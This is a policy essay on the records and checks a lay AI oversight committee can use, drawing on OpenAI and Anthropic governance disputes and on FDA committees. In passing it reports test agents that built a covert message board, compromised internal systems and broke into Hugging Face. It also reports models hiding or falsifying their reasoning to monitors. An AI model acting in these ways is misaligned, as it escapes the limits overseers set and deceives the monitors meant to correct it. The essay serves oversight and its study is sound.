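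Members also have to trust that the developer was candid about what it didn't hand over. METR's pilot review contains a good way to test this. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had shared everything else researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. It asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read the answers, since they were the most likely to notice a false one. It then arranged to interview staff who hadn't seen the answers, to see whether theirs matched. METR had done only one interview when it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

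A committee can copy this without any technical skill. It can ask the developer for a signed version of the checklist and ask the evaluator to list everything the evaluator requested but didn't get. At Anthropic in November, the evaluator's list would have included the cancelled check on computing power. Such a list can't include records the evaluator never knew existed, such as the overlooked set of tests that contained Anthropic's fourth break-in.

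## Internal sign-offs and cases in which overseers were not told

Besides test results, a developer keeps records of its own decisions: who approved a release, who objected, which rules the company set aside, and what went wrong along the way. An oversight body needs these records because the people who brief it don't always pass on what the company knows. That can happen in at least five ways:

- **Omission:** someone knows a relevant fact and doesn't mention it.
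- **Delay:** the overseers hear about it too late to act.
- **False statement:** someone tells them something while knowing it is untrue.
- **Sincere error:** someone tells them something untrue but believes it.
- **A warning that never travelled upward:** somebody in the company saw signs of trouble, but the people who brief the overseers never heard about them.

It matters why overseers were not told, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, a signed promise of candour may deter an executive from lying, but an executive who believes a mistaken report will sign the promise in good faith.

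### OpenAI's board before November 2023

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023 because he was "not consistently candid" with them, but he returned within a week. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, gave her account in a podcast interview in May 2024. Hetzner (2024) highlighted her claim that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. According to PYMNTS, Toner also said that Altman hadn't disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

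Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, replied for OpenAI that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing and found that concerns about product safety or security weren't the reason for it. That doesn't answer Toner, because directors can lose confidence in what a chief executive tells them without thinking the product is dangerous.

OpenAI did not tell its board about the ChatGPT launch, a fairly mild omission by the standards of the time. The company released ChatGPT as a research preview and was surprised by its success. Giving directors inaccurate information about safety processes is worse, because directors who misunderstand the process don't know what to ask for.

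According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's board in late 2022 that a joint safety board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft, had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation, a check that takes no technical skill, and found that the joint board had approved only one. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman lied or was careless.

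Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Windows Central, retelling a *Wall Street Journal* account, reports that Altman didn't mention the test at a board meeting he attended, and that an independent director heard about it afterwards from an employee. When the *New York Times* asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used any OpenAI model, then corrected itself and confirmed that the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. The denial looks like an honest mistake by a spokesman who didn't have the full story.

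The third case is about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, the safety board lost its chance to review the model because Altman made a false statement to a fellow executive, though he might have misunderstood a lawyer.

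The court didn't settle this, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a non-profit. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted the jury's verdict and dismissed those claims. Musk's expert on non-profit boards, the law professor David Schizer, was asked to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports his opinion that a board cannot accept such conduct. That seems right even if the model was harmless, since nobody could have known that without a review.

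Murati also complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Overseers who suspect this can ask two executives the same question separately and compare their answers.

### Safety documents that came late or never came

In 2025 three companies released models without the safety document that people had come to expect. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March but did not publish a model card, its name for a short system card, until 16 April, which left the public uninformed for about three weeks. Google said that the first release was "experimental" and that it had already tested the model for safety.

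OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The following month, it published some of the model's safety results on a new web page. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish a model card until late August, about six weeks after launch.

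No public source establishes what these companies' own overseers had seen by launch day. A committee would want to know whether the testing was late or only the card's publication. Members could have had a copy if the card was finished and awaiting legal review, but if tests were still running, the company had released a model before it knew the results. Dated drafts of the card and dated test records would be enough to show which happened.

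Google and OpenAI both used a label to explain why the usual document wasn't due. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" but opened it to users of its free app within days. Members can ask who chose such a label, and whether they chose it before or after somebody noticed that the document wouldn't be ready.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that binds developers to their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. Its framework calls for special safeguards at that level, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The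 Midas Project argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked this autonomy. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The state attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

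It's hard to call this concealment, because OpenAI included its interpretation in the system card it published with the model. If the Midas Project is right, the company's claim to have complied was untrue and misinformed the public and the state, though it may have been a sincere error. If OpenAI is right, the only fault was a badly written policy. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if a dated note showed that it adopted the narrower reading before anyone knew the model's cybersecurity rating, whereas a note from the week of the launch would suggest that someone came up with the reading because the company needed it.

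### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

Some press accounts suggest that OpenAI ignored warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The Stack, for example, reports that an OpenAI team saw agents engaging in "disallowed internet access" a month before the attack and took no decisive action.

The contents list of OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes two earlier events. In May, agents used Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, to communicate with each other in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need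 to stop the test.

This is the clearest example of a warning that wasn't passed on far enough, although the June alert came from software, and there is no public evidence that an employee tried to alert management without success. The decision on 27 June may have been reasonable given what the staff knew that day. An outage in July could easily have looked like an ordinary computer fault to anyone who hadn't heard about the message board.

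People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice the hacking until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). If so, management didn't know about the hacking before then either. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in late July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, so the committee knew by then. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether committee members had heard about the message board or the outage before the break-in.

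### Staff doubts about the strongest models

The most recent case concerns unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described models that hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks are.

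OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The directors may know all about the debate the article describes, so this may not be a failure to inform anyone inside the companies. Two dozen people out of thousands are also a self-selected group, though 394 OpenAI staff signed a petition about a related worry, called Pacing the Frontier. The public was certainly the last to hear. If the overseers also learned about the doubts from a news site, then nobody inside the companies had passed the warning up to them, and they should ask why.

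The senior people who brief overseers may be more worried than they sound. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Softening a fear in public is a kind of omission, and a committee member can check for it by asking an executive directly whether the briefing matches what they say in private.

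### Dated sign-offs

A member of an oversight body needs no technical skill to check that an internal record exists, when it was made, and who signed it. If the signature is in doubt, the member can phone the person. These checks do not establish that the contents are true. A tester's signature under "these results are complete" shows that the tester said so, but an expert has to check the computer logs to determine whether the results are complete.

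Members can still learn a lot by comparing dates. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had begun testing the model, and the team then had less than a week to finish. A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. Anyone who compared the date of the invitations with the date of the first test would have known that the company had picked a launch day before seeing any results. That doesn't prove it would have ignored a bad result, but having to cancel the party would have made a delay more awkward.

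A sign-off is more useful when it covers only what the signer knows firsthand. If one executive signs that "the model is safe to release", members learn little, because nobody has personal knowledge of everything that claim covers. It is better for the head of cybersecurity testing to sign for the cybersecurity results and for a lawyer to sign for any claim that a review isn't needed. For GPT-4 Turbo, Murati would then have had the lawyer's own words instead of Altman's account of them.

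People can backdate a document, and a part-time overseer is unlikely to notice. The simplest protection is for committee members to receive each sign-off on the day someone signs it. OpenAI announced a similar plan in December 2023, under which the Safety Advisory Group's reports would go to the company's leadership and the board at the same time, as ETV Bharat reported. Management then can't hold a report back or improve it before the board sees it. The committee could ask whether this still happens, and for a list of the reports that its members should have received.

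### Departures from the policy, and written dissent

Two more records deal with disagreement. The first lists every time the company departed from its safety policy, including when it decided that an unclear rule didn't apply. Those decisions need to be listed because companies rarely admit to breaking their own rules, and OpenAI still doesn't think it broke one with GPT-5.3-Codex. An entry for that decision would have given the date, the wording in question, the reading OpenAI chose, and the name of the person who chose it. The Indian test of GPT-4 also belonged on such a list.

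The list should also include every case in which executives overruled their own experts. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. As long as leadership has that power, the committee can at least ask for a record of each time it is used. If the list is empty, somebody should sign a statement that there was nothing to report, so that a person has made a claim that could be shown to be false.

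The second record is written dissent, and the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example of what can happen without it. The evening before the January 1986 launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them and sent NASA a signed recommendation to go ahead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the original written advice or the engineers' continued opposition. Checking the names and dates on the signed recommendation would not have revealed a problem, because the signature was genuine.

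An oversight body can prevent a repeat of this by requiring written objections to accompany the approval. Each person who signs off on part of a release also writes down the best reason against releasing, and anyone who worked on the tests can add an objection that managers may answer but can't delete. Members can then see who objected, read the answer, and ask the objector whether it was good enough, without having to judge who is right about the engineering.

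If everyone has to record a reservation, people learn to protect themselves. Most will record a harmless reservation, and a few will record twenty so that nobody can blame them later, which makes a real warning easy to miss. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* mentions a related weakness of having one central risk team, which can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Members of the oversight body can counter this by asking each person for the one objection that would stop the release if the decision were theirs alone.

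### The incident register

An incident register is a running list of things that went wrong or nearly did. If OpenAI's committee had received one in early July 2026, the register would have listed the improvised message board, the June alert and the Artifactory outage together, provided that somebody had thought each worth entering. Even a reader with no knowledge of computer security might then have asked why the test agents kept turning up in the same system.

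The most useful part of the register for a lay reader is a row of dates for each entry:

| Date in the register | What members can learn from it |
|---|---|
| When it began | How long it went on, compared with the next date |
| When somebody first noticed | Whether the company's own monitoring caught it or an outsider did |
| When somebody decided what to do | Who made the decision, and how senior they were |
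| When top management heard | Whether warnings travel upward |
| When the oversight body heard | Whether management passes them on |

Members can track these gaps over a year. If management usually hears within two days and the oversight body within two months, the delay occurs at the top of the company. If management also hears late, the problem is lower in the company, and demanding more candour from executives will help little.

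Somebody has to define an incident, and a narrow definition keeps the register short. The on-call staff on 27 June didn't think they had a reason to stop the test, so they might have written nothing under a rule like "record every serious safety failure". A rule that depends less on judgement works better, such as recording every alert that a person looked into and every test that somebody considered stopping. This produces many routine entries, but an expert working for the body can sort them, and members can read a random 20 to see what the staff regard as routine.

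A register can only contain events that someone noticed. A member who sees no entries for six months should ask how many alerts the monitoring produced in that time. If it produced none, it may be switched off, as it effectively was for Anthropic's contractors.

### A signed statement that nothing was withheld

Financial auditors already require managers to sign a statement that the information they hand over is complete. Before a release, an oversight body can likewise ask the chief executive and the head of safety to sign a statement that they have given it every result, objection and incident that could reasonably affect its decision.

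Such a statement mainly guards against deliberate omission. An executive who fails to mention something in a meeting can later say that it didn't come up. Signing the statement means making a claim that could be false, so a company lawyer will usually ask careful questions before the executive signs, and those questions may be more useful than the signature itself.

A sign-off is a much weaker safeguard when the person signing doesn't know about the problem. If the June alert went no further than the staff on call, OpenAI's chief executive could have truthfully signed on 1 July that he knew of no attempt by a model to get out of a test. Anthropic's executives could have signed in good faith throughout the 11 months when the company's biological filters weren't running on contractors' messages.

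Claiming ignorance is also a good defence for someone who is dishonest. US law has required chief executives of listed companies to certify their accounts since 2002. The first to be charged with false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. Its accounts contained about $2.7 billion in false entries, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

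Many listed companies deal with this by having managers sign for their own departments before the chief executive signs for the whole company. A developer could do the same, with signatures from each head of testing, from security, and from whoever runs the monitoring. Each statement should include what the signatory did to find out, because a person who has asked nobody can easily sign "I know of nothing". If the signatory writes "I asked these nine people on 4 December, and their answers are attached", members can phone those people to check.

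### Private meetings with safety staff

In the Indian case, an employee mentioned after a meeting what overseers hadn't been told during it. Overseers shouldn't have to rely on chance encounters, so they need regular conversations with safety staff without managers present.

It helps if members choose whom to meet. Suppose 30 people worked on a model's tests and three of them have serious doubts. If members meet 15 of the 30 at random, the chance that they miss all three is

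(15 × 14 × 13) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 0.11

so they have about an 89% chance of meeting at least one doubter. But a doubter may not speak. If each has only an even chance of doing so, the chance that members hear any doubt falls to about 58%. Even if they met all 30, it would be no better than 88%. Making it safe to talk is therefore worth about as much as doubling the number of meetings.

Choosing interviewees at random also gives them some protection. When members meet half the team before every release, nobody has to explain why they were at a meeting. An anonymous poll gives more protection and takes a day. Members could ask everyone who worked on the model one question, "Would you release it now?", and collect the answers through a service that the company doesn't run. A committee at either company could have tested the claims in Mills's article this way. The answers would be opinions, and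 employees can be wrong or have a financial stake in a launch.

Staff have reasons to be careful. OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after this became public in 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) covers this and the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who said OpenAI gave him a warning for sharing a memo about weak security with directors, and later fired him. OpenAI denied that raising concerns with the board had led to his dismissal.

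In an open letter that June, "Right to Warn", 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for, among other things, an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. California law now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel. But a formal channel isn't always enough. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It found no clear channel at Z.ai.

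In February 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

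Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that they had followed the working norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. In the statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

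Both accounts could be largely true. A company has to be able to protect secrets, and safety researchers who work with outsiders are more likely than most to break a rule that nobody has stated clearly. Even if the firings were fair, they affect what information reaches the committee, because a nervous employee will react to the firings and not to the details of the investigation. The committee's members can read the policy, check its date, ask whether the company has punished other people for the same conduct, and hear the three out in person.

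The committee could offer a private conversation to every safety employee who leaves. The head of safety and the ethics lead had both left by August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. Former employees have less to fear from their managers, but they may still hold shares or have signed an agreement. The company should therefore confirm in writing that no agreement stops them from talking to the committee.

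Members need to check what they hear in private, because an employee may be mistaken or may have been rightly overruled. But checking a specific tip is usually much easier than finding the problem from scratch. Once an employee had mentioned the Indian test, a director needed only to ask to see the safety board's approval.

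## A worked request for one release

Medicine has long had part-time committees that judge technical evidence, and two kinds are useful models for an AI oversight body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses advisory committees of outside experts to help it decide whether to approve a drug. Data monitoring committees review the results of a clinical trial while it is running and can recommend stopping it.

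### Advisory committees at the FDA

Members of an FDA advisory committee usually receive two briefings, one from the drug company and one from agency staff who have analysed the company's data. According to FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), a non-binding guidance document, members get both in full, including trade secrets, between 21 and 14 business days before the meeting. The public gets an edited version at least two business days before.

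A former director of the agency's drug centre, writing for RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, points out that these members have other jobs and only a few days to read a company's briefing book. They mostly see summaries, so they must trust that the trial's doctors recorded the truth and that agency staff pass on what they know.

In January 2003, an FDA committee reviewed an antibiotic called Ketek for the second time. The committee had earlier asked for safety data on many more patients, and the company had since run a study of more than 24,000. Agency staff didn't tell the committee that the doctor who had enrolled the most patients was by then under criminal investigation, or that FDA investigators believed the doctor had falsified results.

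The Senate Finance Committee (2006) obtained an email, sent six days before the meeting, in which the FDA's team leader asked how much to tell advisory committee members about these problems. A senior manager replied that spending time on them at the meeting wouldn't generally "be productive". Members saw data that still included the suspect doctor's patients, and voted 11 to 1 that the evidence supported using Ketek for pneumonia and sinusitis. Many of them learned of the problems only in 2006.

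FDA officials later said they had kept quiet to protect the investigation and hadn't relied on the study to approve the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*. Protecting an investigation is a good reason to keep something from the public, but the agency could have told members in confidence, as some of them pointed out to the Senate committee.

A member with no medical training could have found part of the problem by sorting the sites by number of patients. The study plan recommended between 4 and 50 patients per site, and this doctor, whose site would have been first on the list, had enrolled 407.

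A second briefing also helps only if different people write it. Before a 2020 advisory committee meeting on the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, the FDA and the manufacturer, Biogen, wrote a joint briefing. It didn't adequately reflect the differing views inside the agency, according to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022). The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) found that the agency's statisticians had concerns about inconsistent clinical data. No member of the advisory committee voted to recommend traditional approval, but the FDA approved the drug by a faster route in June 2021.

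### Data monitoring committees

In many clinical trials, even the company paying for the trial is not told which patients are getting the new treatment. Often only the data monitoring committee can see, partway through, whether one group of patients is doing worse. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), still a draft in July 2026, recommends that an independent statistician analyse the interim results and present them to committee members in a closed session. A written charter should settle in advance what data members will see and what they can recommend. The company decides whether to follow the committee's recommendation.

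The reports can be short and use very recent data. For RECOVERY, a large British trial of Covid-19 treatments, staff assembled the data about 48 hours before each meeting. Two statisticians each wrote their own code, ran the analysis and compared results. Members of the data monitoring committee received a handful of pages per treatment, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. They still had to trust that hospitals had recorded the data correctly. A committee also needs a good statistician, and experienced ones are scarce, according to studies cited in *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*.

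A monitoring board may notice when a company misinforms the public, but it can't prevent it. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a trial held mainly in the United States. The trial's monitoring board had seen newer data and warned that the company might have used outdated information. Within days, AstraZeneca published a figure of 76%.

An AI oversight body can copy the FDA's separate staff briefing and the trial committee's short report, whose contents everyone agrees on in advance. It usually can't use a control group, which lets a trial committee detect harm that individual cases wouldn't reveal. Its members should therefore be less confident than a trial committee would be after reading the same number of pages.

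### Four members with twelve hours each

This case is invented. A developer plans to release a model to customers in 15 working days and will keep the weights on its own computers. The oversight body has four members, who can each spare 12 hours, and has retained one expert, who has nine working days for the job.

The four members have 48 hours in total. Three meetings that they all attend (an opening call, a briefing from the expert and a final discussion) take 18 of those hours. The ten requests below take 23, which leaves seven for follow-up questions and anything that arrives late. The requests are ordered by value per hour of members' time, and the times are totals for all four members.

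| Request | Who signs it | Members' time | Grade of check | Answer that should delay the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One dated page of the results that would stop this release | Head of testing | 1 hour | Direct | The page doesn't exist, or somebody wrote it after seeing the results |
| 2. A list of what changed since the last model | Heads of training, testing and product | 2 hours | Consistency, then delegated | Something important changed after the tests, or the tests didn't cover it |
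| 3. Fingerprints of the tested and release files | Engineer in charge of the release | 30 minutes | Delegated | They differ and nobody has retested the model |
| 4. Sign-offs, with each person's objections | The lead for each area of testing | 2 hours | Direct | A lead won't sign, or a serious objection has no answer |
| 5. The incident register, with the number of alerts | Head of security | 2 hours | Consistency | The model was involved in a serious incident that nobody can explain |
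| 6. A statement that nothing relevant was withheld | Chief executive and head of safety | 30 minutes | On trust | Either of them refuses to sign |
| 7. The outside evaluator's first draft, and a list of what the evaluator asked for but didn't get | The evaluator | 3 hours | Direct for scope; delegated for findings only if the body chose the evaluator | A problem that could change the conclusion is still open |
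| 8. Dangerous-capability results with and without safeguards, and charts of score against spending | Head of testing | 3 hours | Delegated | The score was near the danger threshold and still rising when testing stopped |
| 9. A list of every test run, and the transcripts the expert picks from it | Head of test systems | 4 hours | Delegated | Runs are missing, or the developer's search missed many planted cases |
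| 10. Ten private half-hour talks with staff chosen at random | Nobody; members keep their own notes | 5 hours | Direct, for what staff think | Somebody has a specific, serious doubt that management can't answer |

The ranking is a judgement, and a different committee might reasonably move the staff talks up, especially if people have recently left the safety team. The test results and transcripts probably contain the most important evidence, but they come low on the list because a lay member learns little from an hour with them, so the expert does most of that work. A body with only eight hours for reading should make the first six requests and record that it didn't make the others.

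All four members should read the first two documents, which take about 45 minutes per person, and can divide up the rest.

The expert has 72 hours. Checking the fingerprints takes three, and comparing the list of changes with the training logs takes eight. Rerunning a few of the most important tests with a bigger budget takes 20, comparing the list of runs with the computer logs takes another eight, and reading transcripts takes 24. The last nine are for writing a short report, which members should receive separately from management's briefing.

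An expert who spends ten minutes on each transcript can read 144 in 24 hours. If 2% of all runs had gone badly wrong, a random sample of that size would still miss all of them about one time in 20. An expert who reports finding no problems should include that figure with the finding.

### What changed since the last model

The list of changes is near the top because it lets members reuse what they learned last time. If they reviewed the previous model three months ago, they mostly need to know which of their old conclusions no longer hold. The list should cover:

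- changes to the training method, the safeguards and the model's written reasoning
- new tools, longer running times, and new kinds of customer
- tests that the developer dropped, added or graded differently
- every safety test on which the new model did worse
- problems that were open at the last release and still are

Suppose ten of the 11 entries on the developer's list are routine. The eleventh is that customers will be able to leave the model working unattended for three days, up from eight hours for the last model. A member looks up the cybersecurity tests and finds that they all used the eight-hour limit. The product team raised the limit and the testers didn't know, though nobody hid it from them.

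The member noticed this by comparing two numbers, which took no knowledge of cybersecurity. If the list arrives on the third business day, the testers have time to run the three-day version before the expert reports on the eleventh, and the release date doesn't have to change. If the list arrives on the twelfth, the release is delayed by about a week.

Approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit conditions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. Members could write four conditions in the minutes: the model version, the safeguards, the tools and the maximum running time. If the developer raises the maximum running time to a week in February, it has to request approval again.

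### Items that arrive late or redacted

If a drug company's briefing arrives too late, the FDA doesn't intend to pass it to members before the meeting. This gives the company a strong incentive to be on time, because it needs the agency's approval. An AI developer's release usually goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so the same rule would reward delay. A developer with an awkward document could send it late, knowing that nobody would read it in time.

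An AI oversight body needs a different rule, and should agree it with management before the first request:

1. Records that already exist are due on the third business day, and test results on the sixth. The expert reports on the eleventh, and members meet on the thirteenth.
2. Late evidence in favour of release doesn't count until members have had it for two business days. If they need it to decide, the release waits.
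3. Bad news counts whenever it arrives, including the night before launch.
4. For each redaction, the developer states how much it removed, why, and who decided. The expert reads the full text on the company's premises.
5. If even the expert can't read it, the claim that depends on it counts as taken on trust. If a bad answer to that claim would have delayed the release, so does the redaction.

The third part needs the most emphasis, because some people will keep their concerns to themselves if they think the deadline for raising them has passed. The fourth part follows the FDA's practice of asking companies to mark exactly how much they have cut from the public version and to justify each cut in detail.

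A body without the power to halt a release can't enforce the second or fifth part, but it can record in the minutes which missing document kept it from reaching a view.

### The objection that this slows releases in a race

Developers believe they are racing one another, so when a committee adds a step, they will object that it helps a less careful competitor. Advisory committees in medicine face a similar complaint. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, called meetings on individual drugs redundant and "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The agency held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*.

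It is hard to defend calling the FDA's advisory committees "redundant". BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that, by the investment bank Jefferies' count, the FDA went against its committees three of seven times in 2025, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024. Whichever side is right, committees that disagree with the agency that often are giving it views it didn't already hold.

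The complaint that the requests create too much work is fairer, but most of the ten are for records that a careful developer keeps anyway, and the expert works while the company prepares its launch. If a developer has to create half of these documents from scratch, members learn that it made its decision without those records.

This reply addresses the burden of the request itself, but an actual delay can also do harm if a rival with weaker safeguards gains customers or influence in the meantime. A week's delay seems worth it to find out whether a model left alone for three days will break into other companies' computers. A three-month delay is much harder to justify on the same evidence, and a body that imposed one on every release would probably lose its powers. If the board committees at all six companies in the White House accord made similar requests, none would fall far behind the others,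 but developers outside the accord could still gain on all six.

### The objection that developers will write to the checklist

A developer that knows the ten requests in advance can produce ten documents that appear to satisfy them. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits will become a checkbox exercise, and want auditors to choose their own measures and protect those measures against gaming.

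For some requests, members want the developer to write to the checklist. Even if a developer names the results that would stop a release only to satisfy its committee, staff can quote the page later. A fingerprint or an automatic log of test runs is also hard to make look better than it is.

The danger is greater with prose documents. The head of testing could set a stopping result so extreme that no model would reach it. Objections could become bland, and staff could stop entering incidents in the register. Members can counter some of this by reserving part of the expert's time for requests the developer doesn't know about in advance. They can also compare the stopping results with the last three models' scores. If the limit rises each time a model approaches it, it isn't stopping any releases.

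The list of requests should change too. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI policy: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting leaves people exposed to harm. Members could drop any request from which they have learned nothing in three releases, then bring it back without warning a year later.

These measures make gaming harder, but they won't stop a developer determined to mislead. They address the problem for machine-made records, but only partly for everything else.

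### The objection that more evidence brings false confidence

The Ketek committee had weeks to read, two sets of experts to question and a study of 24,000 people. It was still badly misinformed, and the long briefing probably made its members more confident. Four people who have spent 48 hours on a model will find it difficult to say that they don't know whether it is safe. The developer can also announce that its oversight body "conducted an extensive review".

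Limiting what members claim is a better answer than asking for less, since a developer can say much the same about a committee that sat through one slide presentation. Members can begin their decision with a list of the statements they took on trust, and the developer can agree to include that list whenever it mentions the review in public.

Members can also test their own judgment. Each writes down the chance that the model will cause a serious incident within six months, once before reading anything and again at the end. If the average falls from 10% to 2%, they should be able to name the checks that justify the change. If they can name only a signed statement and a well-written summary, they have become more confident without learning much. Over several releases they can compare their estimates with what happened, although serious incidents may be too rare to show quickly whether the estimates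 are accurate.

This is the hardest of the three objections, and the reply only partly succeeds. It can keep the written record accurate, but it can't stop the public from taking "reviewed" to mean "safe", or stop tired members from feeling that they must have established something after so much work. The objection is a good reason to word an approval modestly. It would justify asking for less only if knowing less made people more cautious, but in the invented case a committee that had seen almost nothing would probably have let the model be released with the three-day limit untested.

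### When the company is already using the model

If employees already use the model, the release date is too late for much of this request. Brundage and colleagues include internal deployment in the scope of an audit because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

Members should then ask for the incident register first, since weeks of real work may have produced better evidence than any test. They should also ask for one page, signed by the head of security, that lists what the model can reach inside the company. It would be worrying if the model could change its own monitoring, or the code that trains its successor, without a person's approval. Delaying the release wouldn't help in that case, so members should ask the company to remove the access that day and to send the documents for its next model before wide internal use begins.

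### When the company will publish the weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone can copy the files. The developer can't fix flaws in those copies, and they don't include the filters it runs outside the model. People can also fine-tune the model to undo its refusal training.

Members should therefore first request the results without safeguards, including results for versions that the expert has fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. They can mostly disregard the results with safeguards. Before publication, they should also decide whether they would accept the risk of everyone having the fine-tuned model, because an expiry condition in the minutes has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

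The standard of proof should change as well. The FDA notes that trial committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it early for benefit. Similarly, a moderate doubt that wouldn't delay an ordinary release can be enough to delay publishing a model's weights. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers for two or three months, while the model can still be withdrawn, and give the committee the usage records before publishing the weights. The committee would learn about mistakes and common kinds of misuse, but much less about people who plan to remove the safeguards, because they have good reason to wait for the download.
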